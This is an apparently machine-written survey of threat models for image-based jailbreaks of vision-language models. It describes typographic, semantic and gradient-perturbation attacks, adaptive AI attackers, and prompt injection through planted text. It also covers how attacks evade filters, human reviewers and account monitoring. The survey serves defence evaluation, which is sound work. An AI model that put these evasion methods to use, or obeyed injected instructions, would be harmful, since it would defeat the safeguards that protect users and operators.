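# Threat models for image-based jailbreaks of vision-language models: attacker access, frequency, automation and stealth, and the scope of a defence

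## How image-accepting models are jailbroken and what a threat model states

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, explain diagrams and describe photographs. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give an answer its safety rules forbid. In a VLM, the image can carry the forbidden request or give a harmful meaning to typed words that look innocent. Most research on attacks against models that take more than text involves images or video, which feature in 58 of the 65 studies that *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares in detail.

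Each defence against these jailbreaks stops some attackers and lets others through. A threat model states which attackers a defence should stop. To understand a threat model, it helps to know how an image reaches the part of the system that decides whether to refuse.

### From pixels to an answer

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical VLM as an image encoder, a language model and an interface between them. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what each part of the picture contains. Developers often use a ready-made encoder, commonly CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. The interface, or connector, is usually a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. These converted vectors, called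 "visual tokens", are placed alongside the tokens of the typed text, and the language model uses both to write its answer. Gemma-3-12B represents an image with up to 256 visual tokens and InternVL3-8B with up to 1,792, according to *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026).

Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, are "natively multimodal", meaning their developers trained them on pictures and text together instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model.

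### Why training on text may not cover pictures

When developers attach an encoder to a finished language model, the language model has usually learned from written examples to refuse harmful requests. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in the training that follows. Developers commonly freeze the encoder and train only the connector and the language model, so the encoder gets no safety training. This training can also weaken the refusals that the language model had already learned, and the loss grows with the share of the parameters that developers change.

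Early measurements showed a wide gap between models' safety on text and on images. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models with the same harmful content in both forms. On pornographic content, Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, responded safely in 71% of cases when the content was text and in 4% when it was an image.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten VLMs, four of them natively multimodal, with a neutral typed request whose meaning depended on the picture. Refusal rates across models ranged from 10% to 93% when the picture showed something harmful and from 62% to 100% when it contained harmful text, and all ten models refused the text more often. Today's models evidently read words in a picture and apply to them much of what they learned about typed words. The same study traced refusal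 to about 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total. Disabling them cut refusals substantially, and the search found no comparable group for harmful images. The test inputs were not tuned to defeat the models, so the refusal rates are better evidence of where refusal comes from than of how the models would fare against a determined attacker.

Studies disagree somewhat about where a model loses the signal that an image is harmful. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found that in Qwen2-VL the vectors of harmful images land far from the region where the language model places unsafe words, which would suggest that the connector translates them poorly. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues place the main loss later. They built pairs of everyday scenes that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a traffic light, and asked three models whether a request was safe given the picture. In 61 of the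 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture safe, it still answered a direct question about the dangerous detail correctly, so it had the information but did not use it in its verdict. If the same is true of jailbreaks, improving a model's vision will not be enough to fix the problem.

Pictures also differ from text in that they consist of numbers that can be changed by tiny amounts. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 of these numbers. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program that searches for a harmful wording has to try out replacements. With a picture, anyone who holds the model's parameters can use the gradient to work out whether a small increase in each number would make a chosen answer more or less likely. Repeated small steps in the favourable direction can then add up to a large change in the model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues define the task as finding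 a change δ to the input X that maximises the probability of harmful content in the output F(X + δ), while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. If ε is small, a person may not notice the change.

### Three families of attack

A typographic attack puts the harmful text in the image instead of the typed message. A harmless example is a photograph of a handwritten note that reads "What is the capital of Peru?", sent with a typed request to answer the question in the picture. A filter that checks only typed text would miss a harmful question sent this way. The attacker needs an account, a way to put words in an image, and a model that can read them.

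A semantic image attack relies on what the picture shows, or on how the picture and text combine. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues give an innocent example of such a combination, in which a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge is paired with a question about whether one can stand beyond the railing. Neither the photograph nor the question is dangerous alone. A jailbreaker would choose such a pairing on purpose, so that the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines the two. The attacker needs a suitable picture, found or made with an image generator, and some skill in guessing how the model will read it, but no knowledge of the model's internals.

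Perturbation attacks use the gradient search. In a harmless example, a photograph of a cat is altered so slightly that a person still sees a cat but the model describes a dog. The attacker can get gradients from the target model, from its image encoder if that part is public, or from a substitute model, hoping that the altered image also works on the target. Without any of these, an attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the target many times. The changes can also be obvious to a person. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks, including one with three versions. Two limit the distortion, and the third starts from random noise and has no limit.

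Real attacks combine these techniques. The Hades attack, also in that comparison, puts drawn text, a generated harmful picture and an optimised perturbation into a single image. A defence that handles one family may therefore have to handle it in combination with the others.

### When the user is the victim

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads for an innocent user. For example, a user might photograph a flyer and ask an assistant to summarize it, but the flyer's small print contains an instruction to recommend a particular shop. If the assistant follows it, the recommendation breaks no safety rule, but the user gets something other than what they asked for.

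Jain and colleagues place jailbreaks and prompt injection in separate families. Of their 65 studies, 21 are on jailbreaks and safety and 14 are on the control of a model's behaviour. Other sources use the terms less consistently. The OECD's summary of a taxonomy by NIST, the US standards institute, lists direct and indirect prompt injection together, and writers often use "direct prompt injection" for something the user types, which may well be a jailbreak. Asking who is attacking whom is a safer way to distinguish the two than relying on these labels.

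The defence needed depends on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A jailbreaker chooses both the image and the words, reads the reply and can try again. A defence against this attacker has to recognise a forbidden answer. Someone who plants text in a flyer controls only the flyer, may not know what the user will ask, and has reason to keep the user from noticing the text. Here the defence has to recognise whose instruction the model is following, even when the instruction looks harmless. Both attackers can use the same technique. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which altered images made a model operate tools such as a calendar, although the user's message had not asked for this.

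### How researchers count a success

Most results in this field are given as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. That share depends on how repeated attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three versions of ASR. The first averages over all attempts, the second counts a request as broken if any of N attempts works, and the third counts it as broken if any of several variants of the attack works. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests ten times and succeeds exactly once on each, the averaged ASR is 10% and the any-of-ten ASR is 100%.

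The other choice is the judge, the procedure that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. It may be a list of refusal phrases, a purpose-built classifier, or a general language model with grading instructions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three text-only models and scored them in several ways. An attack that translates requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under the phrase list, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also checked how specific and convincing the answer was. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

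The measured success rate of image attacks also depends on the judge. In tests by Weng and colleagues on models from 2023 and early 2024, a typographic attack had an average ASR of 52% with GPT-4 as judge and 25% with a dedicated classifier. They suspect that the models often described the harmful content of the image without answering the request, and that only GPT-4 counted this as harm. Changing the judge can also reverse which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the judge's single open-ended verdict with a series of simpler tasks. This helps avoid false alarms but misses some real jailbreaks.

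A low ASR can also mislead. Two of the model families in the tests by Weng and colleagues seemed to resist the typographic attack because they misunderstood it, so a model that read the images better might have been easier to jailbreak. InstructBLIP repeated the words in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 output an apology for being unable to generate images.

### What a threat model states

The taxonomy from NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For a VLM defence it is practical to write down four things:

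- The goal is what the attacker counts as a win, which might be any forbidden answer at all or a detailed and correct one in a single dangerous field.
- Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, and also whether they know that the defence exists and how it works.
- Capability is what they can do: upload pictures, write the accompanying text, read the parameters of the model or of one component.
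- Resources are the attempts, time, computing power and money they can spend.

Access, attempt frequency, automation and stealth describe the attacker in more detail. Capability needs particular care with VLMs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that an attacker no longer needs the whole system, since a corrupted input to the image encoder can cause errors in every later component. A company may keep its language model secret but use an encoder that anyone can download.

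Weng and colleagues tested AdaShield-A, a defence that adds a protective instruction to the input, against an attack that uses generated pictures with keywords drawn into them. The defence cut the attack's average ASR across six models from about 22% to 2%. The attack did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers did not test AdaShield-A against perturbation attacks because its designers had not built it for them. The 2% therefore measures the success of an attacker who prepares pictures by a known method and sends them in. It is not an estimate for an attacker who has the encoder's gradients, or for one who studies the protective instruction and redraws the picture after every refusal. Either of them might do no better than 2%, or might succeed most of the time.

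## Describing attackers by access, frequency, automation and stealth

Describing an attacker, such as the one in the AdaShield-A test, requires several separate facts. For example, access to a model's parameters doesn't determine how many attempts an attacker makes. An attacker with no access may still try a thousand times, and one with full access may need to send only one picture.

Published classification schemes cover some of these properties. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) rate 34 attacks on text models. They record the access an attack needs, whether it uses the model's replies, what else the attacker must have, and whether a person or a program designs the prompt. Their table has no column for stealth or the number of attempts. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by access, by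 whether they happen during training or use, by how they manipulate the prompt, and by whether they extend to images, tools or memory. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify 116 attacks on language models and on agents (models that plan and use tools) by access, route of entry and persistence, among other things. For VLMs, *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) collects about 13 attacks from white-box and black-box settings.

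No published scheme for VLMs appears to combine frequency, automation and stealth into tiers. The tiers below therefore combine parts that researchers developed separately, some for text models or older image classifiers.

### Access to the model

Ye and colleagues define access by what the attacker knows. Let x be an input, y the model's output, θ its parameters, A its architecture and ∇L the gradients. The three usual levels are then sets of knowledge:

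- White-box: {x, y, θ, A, ∇L}
- Grey-box: {x, y, A}
- Black-box: {x, y}

The black-box category includes two kinds of attacker. One sends inputs to the target and reads the replies while building the attack, and the other never contacts the target until the attack is finished. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test suite for attacks and defences, lists black-box and transfer attacks separately, alongside white-box attacks and a baseline of jailbreaks written by people. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) merges the two, describing black-box perturbation attacks on VLMs as white-box attacks that transfer.

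The term "grey-box" is also ambiguous. Ye and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model's design and can train an imitation of it. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, use it for an attacker who has the image encoder with all its parameters. In the four open VLMs they tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of one Qwen model share an encoder, so anyone who downloads the small model also has the large model's encoder.

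Zini and colleagues made all four models misdescribe a picture at least 93% of the time, using only the encoder and changing pixels by at most 5% of the brightness range. Making a model give a description the attacker chose was harder, with success rates from 2% to 41%. A wrong description breaks no safety rule, so these results aren't jailbreaks, but they show how much an attacker can do with a small public part of the system.

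Attacks on a VLM can sensibly be sorted into four levels of access, based on what the attacker reads from the target while building the attack.

- **None.** The attacker learns nothing from the target before sending the finished attack. They may have built it on another model or filled in a template.
- **Queries.** The attacker sends inputs and reads the replies. Some services also return the probabilities behind an answer, which reveal more than the text does, so a specification should mention them.
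- **Partial.** The attacker holds a working component, usually a public image encoder.
- **Full.** The attacker has all the parameters and can compute gradients through the whole model.

HarmBench's four image methods fall at the two ends of this list. Two need full access because they use gradients, one to adjust the whole image and the other to adjust a patch of it. The other two, an image of the harmful text and a plain harmful request, need no access. On models from early 2024, attacks that adjusted pixels by gradient had relatively high success rates, while images of text had low ones.

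### Knowledge of the defence

An attacker can have all of a model's parameters without knowing anything about the filter a company runs in front of it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) therefore treat information about the defence as a separate category from information about the model, its data and its training.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker by what they know about the defence. Its own defence protects text models by inserting punctuation at chosen places in the user's prompt before the model reads it. A defence-unaware attacker builds jailbreaks against the undefended model. A defence-aware attacker knows that something alters the prompt but doesn't know the rule it follows. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can tune the attack against the model and the defence together.

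The same levels apply to images. If a company scans uploaded pictures, the three attackers are someone who does not know about the scan, someone who knows about it, and someone who has a copy of the scanner. The level depends on whether any step in building the attack used facts about the defence, and the attack is adaptive if one did.

Reš and colleagues tested 22 types of attack on 33 models, but always with fixed prompts, so their results apply to the defence-unaware attacker. They state this limit, which most defence papers don't, and claim no robustness against the rule-aware attacker. Their tests also don't show how the defence would do against someone who merely suspects it is there. An attacker who can send queries may soon suspect a filter if a stock refusal reads unlike the model's usual writing.

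### How often the attacker tries

The idea of attack frequency comes from work on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) splits the threat model into four aspects: the kind of error the attacker wants, what they know, whether they want one particular wrong answer, and attack frequency. A one-time attack optimises the altered image once. An iterative attack updates it repeatedly, which usually works better but takes more computing time and more queries to the classifier. An attacker who must produce the image in real time has to use a one-time attack.

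This definition treats updates to the image and queries to the target as roughly the same thing. For VLMs, updates can far outnumber queries, because an attacker with the parameters can make all the updates on their own computer, where a company running the same model as a service would not see them. *Robust CLIP* (2024) altered images so that LLaVA, an early open VLM, would output a chosen sentence, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 2 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded 59.3% of the time after 500 updates and every time after 10,000.

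Frequency is a clearer measure if it counts only the inputs that reach the target, with offline work listed under resources. *Fair ASR* (2026) takes this approach when comparing jailbreaks, limiting each attack to the same number of calls to the target. It argues against adding up all the computation because that combines resources with different practical limits, and because outsiders generally cannot find out how much computation a closed model uses for a reply.

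Attack frequency can be described as one attempt, a few, or many. Any boundary between "a few" and "many" is a convention, so a specification should give the number of attempts. It should also include whether the attacker sees each reply before trying again, because ten variants prepared in advance are a weaker test of a defence than ten attempts each revised after the previous refusal.

It also matters whether attempts are counted per jailbreak found or per request, because an attacker may make a thousand attempts to find a universal jailbreak and then need only one attempt per request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding such a reusable jailbreak for a given model and field, such as biology or explosives. It considers a "smart" attacker, who screens candidates before testing the promising ones thoroughly, and a "blind" one, who runs the full test on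 every candidate. Their costs can differ even though they have the same access and list of candidates.

None of these counts measures how common an attack is. An attack that works on the first attempt but takes expertise may be rarer than one that needs fifty attempts but can be run with a program someone has shared.

### How much of the work software does

A quick way to find the level of automation is to look at what happens after a refusal. In a manual attack, a person reads the reply and tries something else. In a template attack, software puts each request into a fixed layout and moves on to the next request whatever the reply. In a search, an algorithm makes variations and keeps the ones that score best. An adaptive AI attacker reads the reply and writes the next attempt.

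Automation does not depend on access. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) arranges text jailbreaks in a hierarchy that ends with attacks written, refined and judged by language models. Every attack in the hierarchy is black-box, but later ones adapt better and scale more easily.

*IDEATOR* (2025) brought this top level to images. It uses one VLM, together with an image generator, to attack another VLM and refine the attack over several rounds. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), Cui, Pang and colleagues point out that earlier iterative attacks change the pictures and words but keep the same strategy and attacking model. Their method rewrites the attacker's strategy after reviewing groups of attempts, then trains the attacker on what succeeded. It reached an ASR of 81.0% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 78.9% on a preview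 of the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A specification that includes adaptive AI attackers should therefore state whether the attacker can learn from one request to the next.

An attack with a low level of automation may still have taken a lot of work to develop. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures attacks by the total computation that goes into them, and notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would then count as requiring no computation. The automation level similarly leaves out the work of finding a template layout that works, because it describes only how the attack runs now. Xu and colleagues found that most text jailbreaks still rely heavily on strategies that people devised.

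### Stealth and the observer

To call an attack stealthy means little without naming who is looking. Fenaux and Kerschbaum make this precise with a concept from cryptography, the distinguisher. This is any observer D that looks at an input x and outputs 1 for "attack" or 0 for "ordinary". Stealth depends on the gap between how often the observer flags attacks and how often it flags ordinary inputs:

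ζ = | Pr[D(x) = 1 when x is an attack] − Pr[D(x) = 1 when x is ordinary] |

If ζ is zero, the observer cannot tell the two apart. This is rarely achievable, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an attack stealthy if the gap shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the number of inputs.

Suppose a filter flags 60% of attack images and 5% of ordinary ones, while a human reviewer flags 5% of each. The gap between the two rates is 0.55 for the filter and zero for the reviewer, so the attack is hidden from the reviewer but not from the filter.

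Fenaux and Kerschbaum assume an observer with roughly human abilities and treat the usual limits on pixel changes as a stand-in for that observer. A VLM defence has at least three possible observers: a person looking at the image, an automatic filter, and the operator's account monitoring. The formula works for all three, but for account monitoring x has to be the account's history rather than a single picture, because a hundred pictures that each look harmless may form a suspicious series.

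How much an attacker has to hide depends on the situation. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use five situations from earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues. In the first four, the attacker must make a change nobody can notice, make a change that preserves the picture's content, send a picture that arouses no suspicion, or include certain content. In the fifth, the attacker can send anything. A jailbreaker uploading pictures to their own account often has that freedom as far as human onlookers are concerned, but someone who hides instructions in a flyer does not.

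The level of stealth is thus the set of observers that the attack evades, which may be empty. An observer belongs in the set if a test has shown that it flags the attack about as often as it flags ordinary inputs. Without such a test, the accurate entry for that observer is "untested". A small pixel change is evidence only about whether people will notice the attack.

### Writing the specification down

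With the attacker's goal and offline resources stated separately, the rest of the specification fits into a tuple, an ordered list with one entry per attribute:

(access, knowledge of the defence, attempts, automation, observers evaded)

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) tests a defence that converts the main objects and any writing in a picture into text, then has the model check that text together with the user's words. The test uses MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that pairs each of 1,680 harmful requests with three ready-made pictures. The attacker in this test is (none, unaware, one attempt, template, untested). Against this attacker, the defence lowered the ASR on MiniGPT-4, a 2023 model, from about 47% to 1.4%. Wang and colleagues leave perturbation attacks and multi-turn conversations to future work.

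The same notation can describe attacks. Three of the six attacks in the table below date from 2023. FigStep is a typographic attack. The visual adversarial example of Qi and colleagues is a single optimised image that works on many requests. Jailbreak in Pieces combines an innocent-looking altered image with a generic typed question. The other three are IDEATOR, Defense2Attack and the trained attacker of Cui and colleagues. In *Defense-to-Attack*, Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) built Defense2Attack from an optimised image, a rewritten request and a short generated ending.

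| Attack | Access | Attempts at the target | Automation | Observers it is meant to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | None | One | Template | A filter that reads only typed text |
| Visual adversarial example | Full | One | Search | A person, in versions with small pixel changes |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | Partial | One | Search | A person, and a filter that reads only typed text |
| Defense2Attack | Full | One | Search, with a trained text generator | Not named |
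| IDEATOR | Queries | Several, with replies | Adaptive AI | – |
| Trained attacker of Cui and colleagues | Queries | Many, across requests | Adaptive AI that learns | – |

Each entry gives the minimum that the attack needs, which may be less than its designers had in their tests. A dash marks attacks that have no observer to evade and get their feedback from whether the target gives a harmful answer. The table has no column for knowledge of the defence because that depends on the test, not the attack. For example, a FigStep image can come from someone who has never heard of the defence or from someone who has studied it for weeks.

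### Why the levels do not form a ladder

The attributes affect one another, which makes attackers hard to rank from weakest to strongest. Each attempt adds to the record that account monitoring can examine, so an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts has trouble staying hidden from the operator. An attacker with full access to the model can largely avoid this problem by doing the trial and error on a private copy and sending only the result.

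Sometimes the way an attack is delivered determines how often the attacker can try. *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents* (2025) considers VLMs that operate a phone for the phone's owner, and attackers who plant text in an app. The attacker must write the text before the owner uses the app and cannot revise it afterwards, so the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. The text must also fit on the screen and escape the owner's notice. This is closer to indirect prompt injection than to a jailbreak, but the same constraints would apply to any attack planted in advance.

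The type of automation affects how much an attacker relies on feedback and how easily the attack is detected. An AI attacker that adapts to the model's replies learns little if every reply is the same short refusal. Xu and colleagues observed that, in text attacks, prompts that reuse a fixed template are easier to detect.

Making the changes to an image less visible to people can also take more computing time. In the *Robust CLIP* experiment, 500 updates were enough to succeed every time when the limit on pixel changes was 4 steps, but not when it was 2.

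Because of these trade-offs, many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked. One attacker is at least as strong as another only if they are at least as strong on every attribute:

a ≥ b if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i

If attacker A can do everything attacker B can, a defence that withstands A also withstands B. But if each is stronger on some attribute, a result against one implies nothing about the other. Attackers therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, one attacker might have the model's parameters but send only one image, while another has only an account but lets an AI attacker make 500 attempts. A developer worried about both needs to test against both.

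Fenaux and Kerschbaum order the attacker's information in this way and draw it as Hasse diagrams, in which lines connect each level to those directly above it and unranked levels have no line between them. Their survey also found that attackers who lacked information about an image classifier did almost as well if they had information about its training data or training process, which is a reason to distrust simple rankings.

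Attackers cannot always be ranked, even by access alone. An attacker who has the image encoder but never sees a reply knows something that an attacker who sees replies but lacks the encoder does not, and vice versa. Full access to the parameters does include the ability to query the bare model, because the attacker can run their own copy. But a company's service may add hidden instructions and filters that the copy lacks, and only someone who queries the service sees their effect.

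### What a threat model can leave out

The usual labels leave much about an attacker unspecified. In Defense2Attack, Zhao and colleagues describe a white-box attacker who has the model's parameters but not its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its training data or the safeguards that run alongside it. "White-box" here therefore describes access to the model but not to the system around it, and the attacker is unaware of the defence.

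Zhao and colleagues also describe the attack as single-shot and as needing no computationally intensive optimisation. The method sends the target one final input, but first it optimises the image for 5,000 steps and trains the text generator for about 200 rounds on replies from a VLM. When they compare their single attempt with the five allowed to an earlier attack, BAP, they count only final submissions. That count is fair for a defender concerned with account monitoring, but it is misleading as a measure of how much work an attacker must do.

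The formal problem statement mentions "increasing stealthiness" but does not specify who or what the attack should be hidden from. Each pixel value can change by up to 32 steps out of 255, sixteen times the smaller limit in *Robust CLIP*, so a person might well notice the change.

The experiments involve two attackers. On three open VLMs, the attacker had the parameters, and the ASR on MM-SafetyBench was between 77% and 82%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model from 2024, the attacker used images built on the open models, and the ASR was between 50% and 57%. The Gemini results list the model on which each image was built but not the model whose replies trained the text generator. If the generator was trained on an open model's replies, the attacker had no access to Gemini. If it was trained on Gemini's replies, the attacker queried Gemini, probably a great many times. The first attacker is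 (full, unaware, one attempt, search, not named). The second is the same except for access, which could be none or queries. If it was queries, "one attempt" would be wrong too.

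## Three views on which attackers a defence must withstand

Many attackers cannot be ranked, so anyone who tests a defence has to choose which ones to include. Researchers tend to choose in one of three ways. On the worst-case view, a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker the testers can devise, with full access to the model and full knowledge of the defence. On the deployment view, it should be tested against the people who actually attack a running service, who have access only to its interface. On the budget view, it should be tested against any attacker who stays within a stated budget. Much of the argument about these views comes from work on text models and image classifiers, and not all of it applies to VLMs.

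### The worst-case view

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argue that designers should assume the attacker knows exactly how a defence works, because nobody can expect to keep the method secret.

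They do allow small secrets on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing an output with the expected one, then subtract it. A hidden protective instruction in a VLM's prompt is easy to replace, but it also fails the second condition if a user can get the model to repeat it.

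The view also has a mathematical argument behind it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define a model's weakness at an input x as the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, d measures how far two outputs differ, and C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may send. Enlarging C(x) can raise the maximum but never lower it, which is a reason to test with the largest set possible. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to access, arguing that robustness to an attacker with full access implies robustness to one without it, but not the reverse.

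Nobody can compute this maximum for a large model. An attack gives only a lower bound, since a better attack may exist. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. Random testing is weaker still, as Carlini and colleagues show with the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

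Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, argue that the narrower a defence's threat model, the more likely the defence is to break when someone loosens the constraints. Their example is a defence for text models with a mathematical guarantee. It cut the user's text into every possible piece and used a second model to check whether any piece was a harmful instruction. If the attacker left the original instruction in the text, it would be one of the pieces, so the defence would catch it as reliably as the second model could recognise it.

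Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker change the instruction too. They found an input that the second model did not flag as harmful but that still drew a harmful reply from the target. The guarantee was correct, but it covered only attackers who did not change the instruction. They demonstrated the method on an example and did not estimate how often it would work.

The record of published defences supports the worst-case view. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports breaking seven of nine image-classifier defences accepted at one leading conference. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences that protect text models against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted each attack to the defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported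 attack success rates near zero.

Holders of this view do not ask every defence to stop every attack. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack refutes a defence only if the attack stays within the limits the defence's designers stated. If designers claim robustness to changes up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the claim.

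The best objection to testing defences against attackers with full access to a model is that these attackers do not need a jailbreak. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that someone who holds a model's parameters can retrain it until it stops refusing. If the parameters are secret, no outsider has full access. Jain and colleagues call robustness to attackers with full access "only an aspirational goal".

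One reply is that the test is meant to measure the defence and doesn't have to represent a realistic attacker. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that image classifiers are usually tested with full access because it allows the strongest attacks, which give the most accurate estimate of robustness. A second reply is that someone attacking a VLM may have full access to only the image encoder and still have to get past the refusals of a language model they cannot retrain. Zini and colleagues consider full access to the encoder realistic because many competitive VLMs, including Granite-Vision, Qwen-VL, Phi-Vision and FastVLM, are public.

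The reply about measurement depends on full-access attacks being strong, but full-access text attacks are often weak. Schwinn and colleagues concede that automated text attacks do worse than human jailbreakers and often fail even on undefended models.

Images are easier to optimise than text because pixels can change by tiny amounts. In a 2023 experiment, Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, an open text model, by adjusting the vectors that represent words, which can also change by tiny amounts. The attack needed an average of 8.8 gradient steps to make the model begin to comply, and it worked on every request in the test set. Pixels have a limited range and pass through an encoder first, so the figure does not apply directly to images. Still, a full-access test probably reveals more about a VLM than about a text model.

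### The deployment view

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes its attacker as "merely a regular user", who cannot run the model because it is not public or because they lack the hardware. The attacker sends one message with a picture, reads the reply, and can at most adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. With only this access, FigStep's typographic attack reached an average ASR of 82.5% on six open VLMs from 2023. Results like these are a good argument for the deployment view, because a developer whose model can be jailbroken with a picture of text has more urgent work than stopping gradient searches.

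Designers of defences make similar assumptions. DAVSP, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), shrinks each uploaded picture and surrounds it with a trained border that makes the model more sensitive to harmful requests. They assume an attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs, and exclude attackers with full access to the model as "rarely applicable in practical deployment scenarios such as API-based services". *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) adds that gradient attacks tend to be specific to one model and transfer poorly to others.

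Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tested seven security tools that filter the inputs and outputs of text models. They assume an attacker who uses a chat window or an application built on a language model. They exclude attack strings found by gradient search because finding them requires strong technical expertise and significant resources. They base this choice on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), the main statement of the deployment view.

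Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and technology companies, looked for gradient attacks in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector examines screenshots with several image classifiers. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human review. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been deliberate evasions. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). These tricks were enough to confuse the detector, and none of them requires a gradient.

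They also describe how Facebook fights spam. An upload passes through four layers of checks, which look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Most researchers attack only a model of the kind used in the last layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, so they learn less from the system's replies than they would in an experiment on a single model.

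Apruzzese and colleagues conclude from this that economics drives security for both attackers and defenders. They propose that a defender estimate an attack's likelihood from its costs and benefits to the attacker, combine that likelihood with the possible damage to get a risk, and compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses similar reasoning to conclude that many threats do not justify the cost of making a model robust, because an attack is unlikely or ordinary security measures work better, though it also identifies cases where robust models are necessary. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the six most studied kinds of attack all apply in practice, but that researchers often give the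 attacker information that real attackers rarely have.

This evidence comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing study examined only pages that the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would produce a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, and that page would never have reached the reviewers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a gradient attack from a lucky guess with certainty. They end their paper by remarking that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet!" The study also predates the public VLMs that a jailbreaker can now download and practise on.

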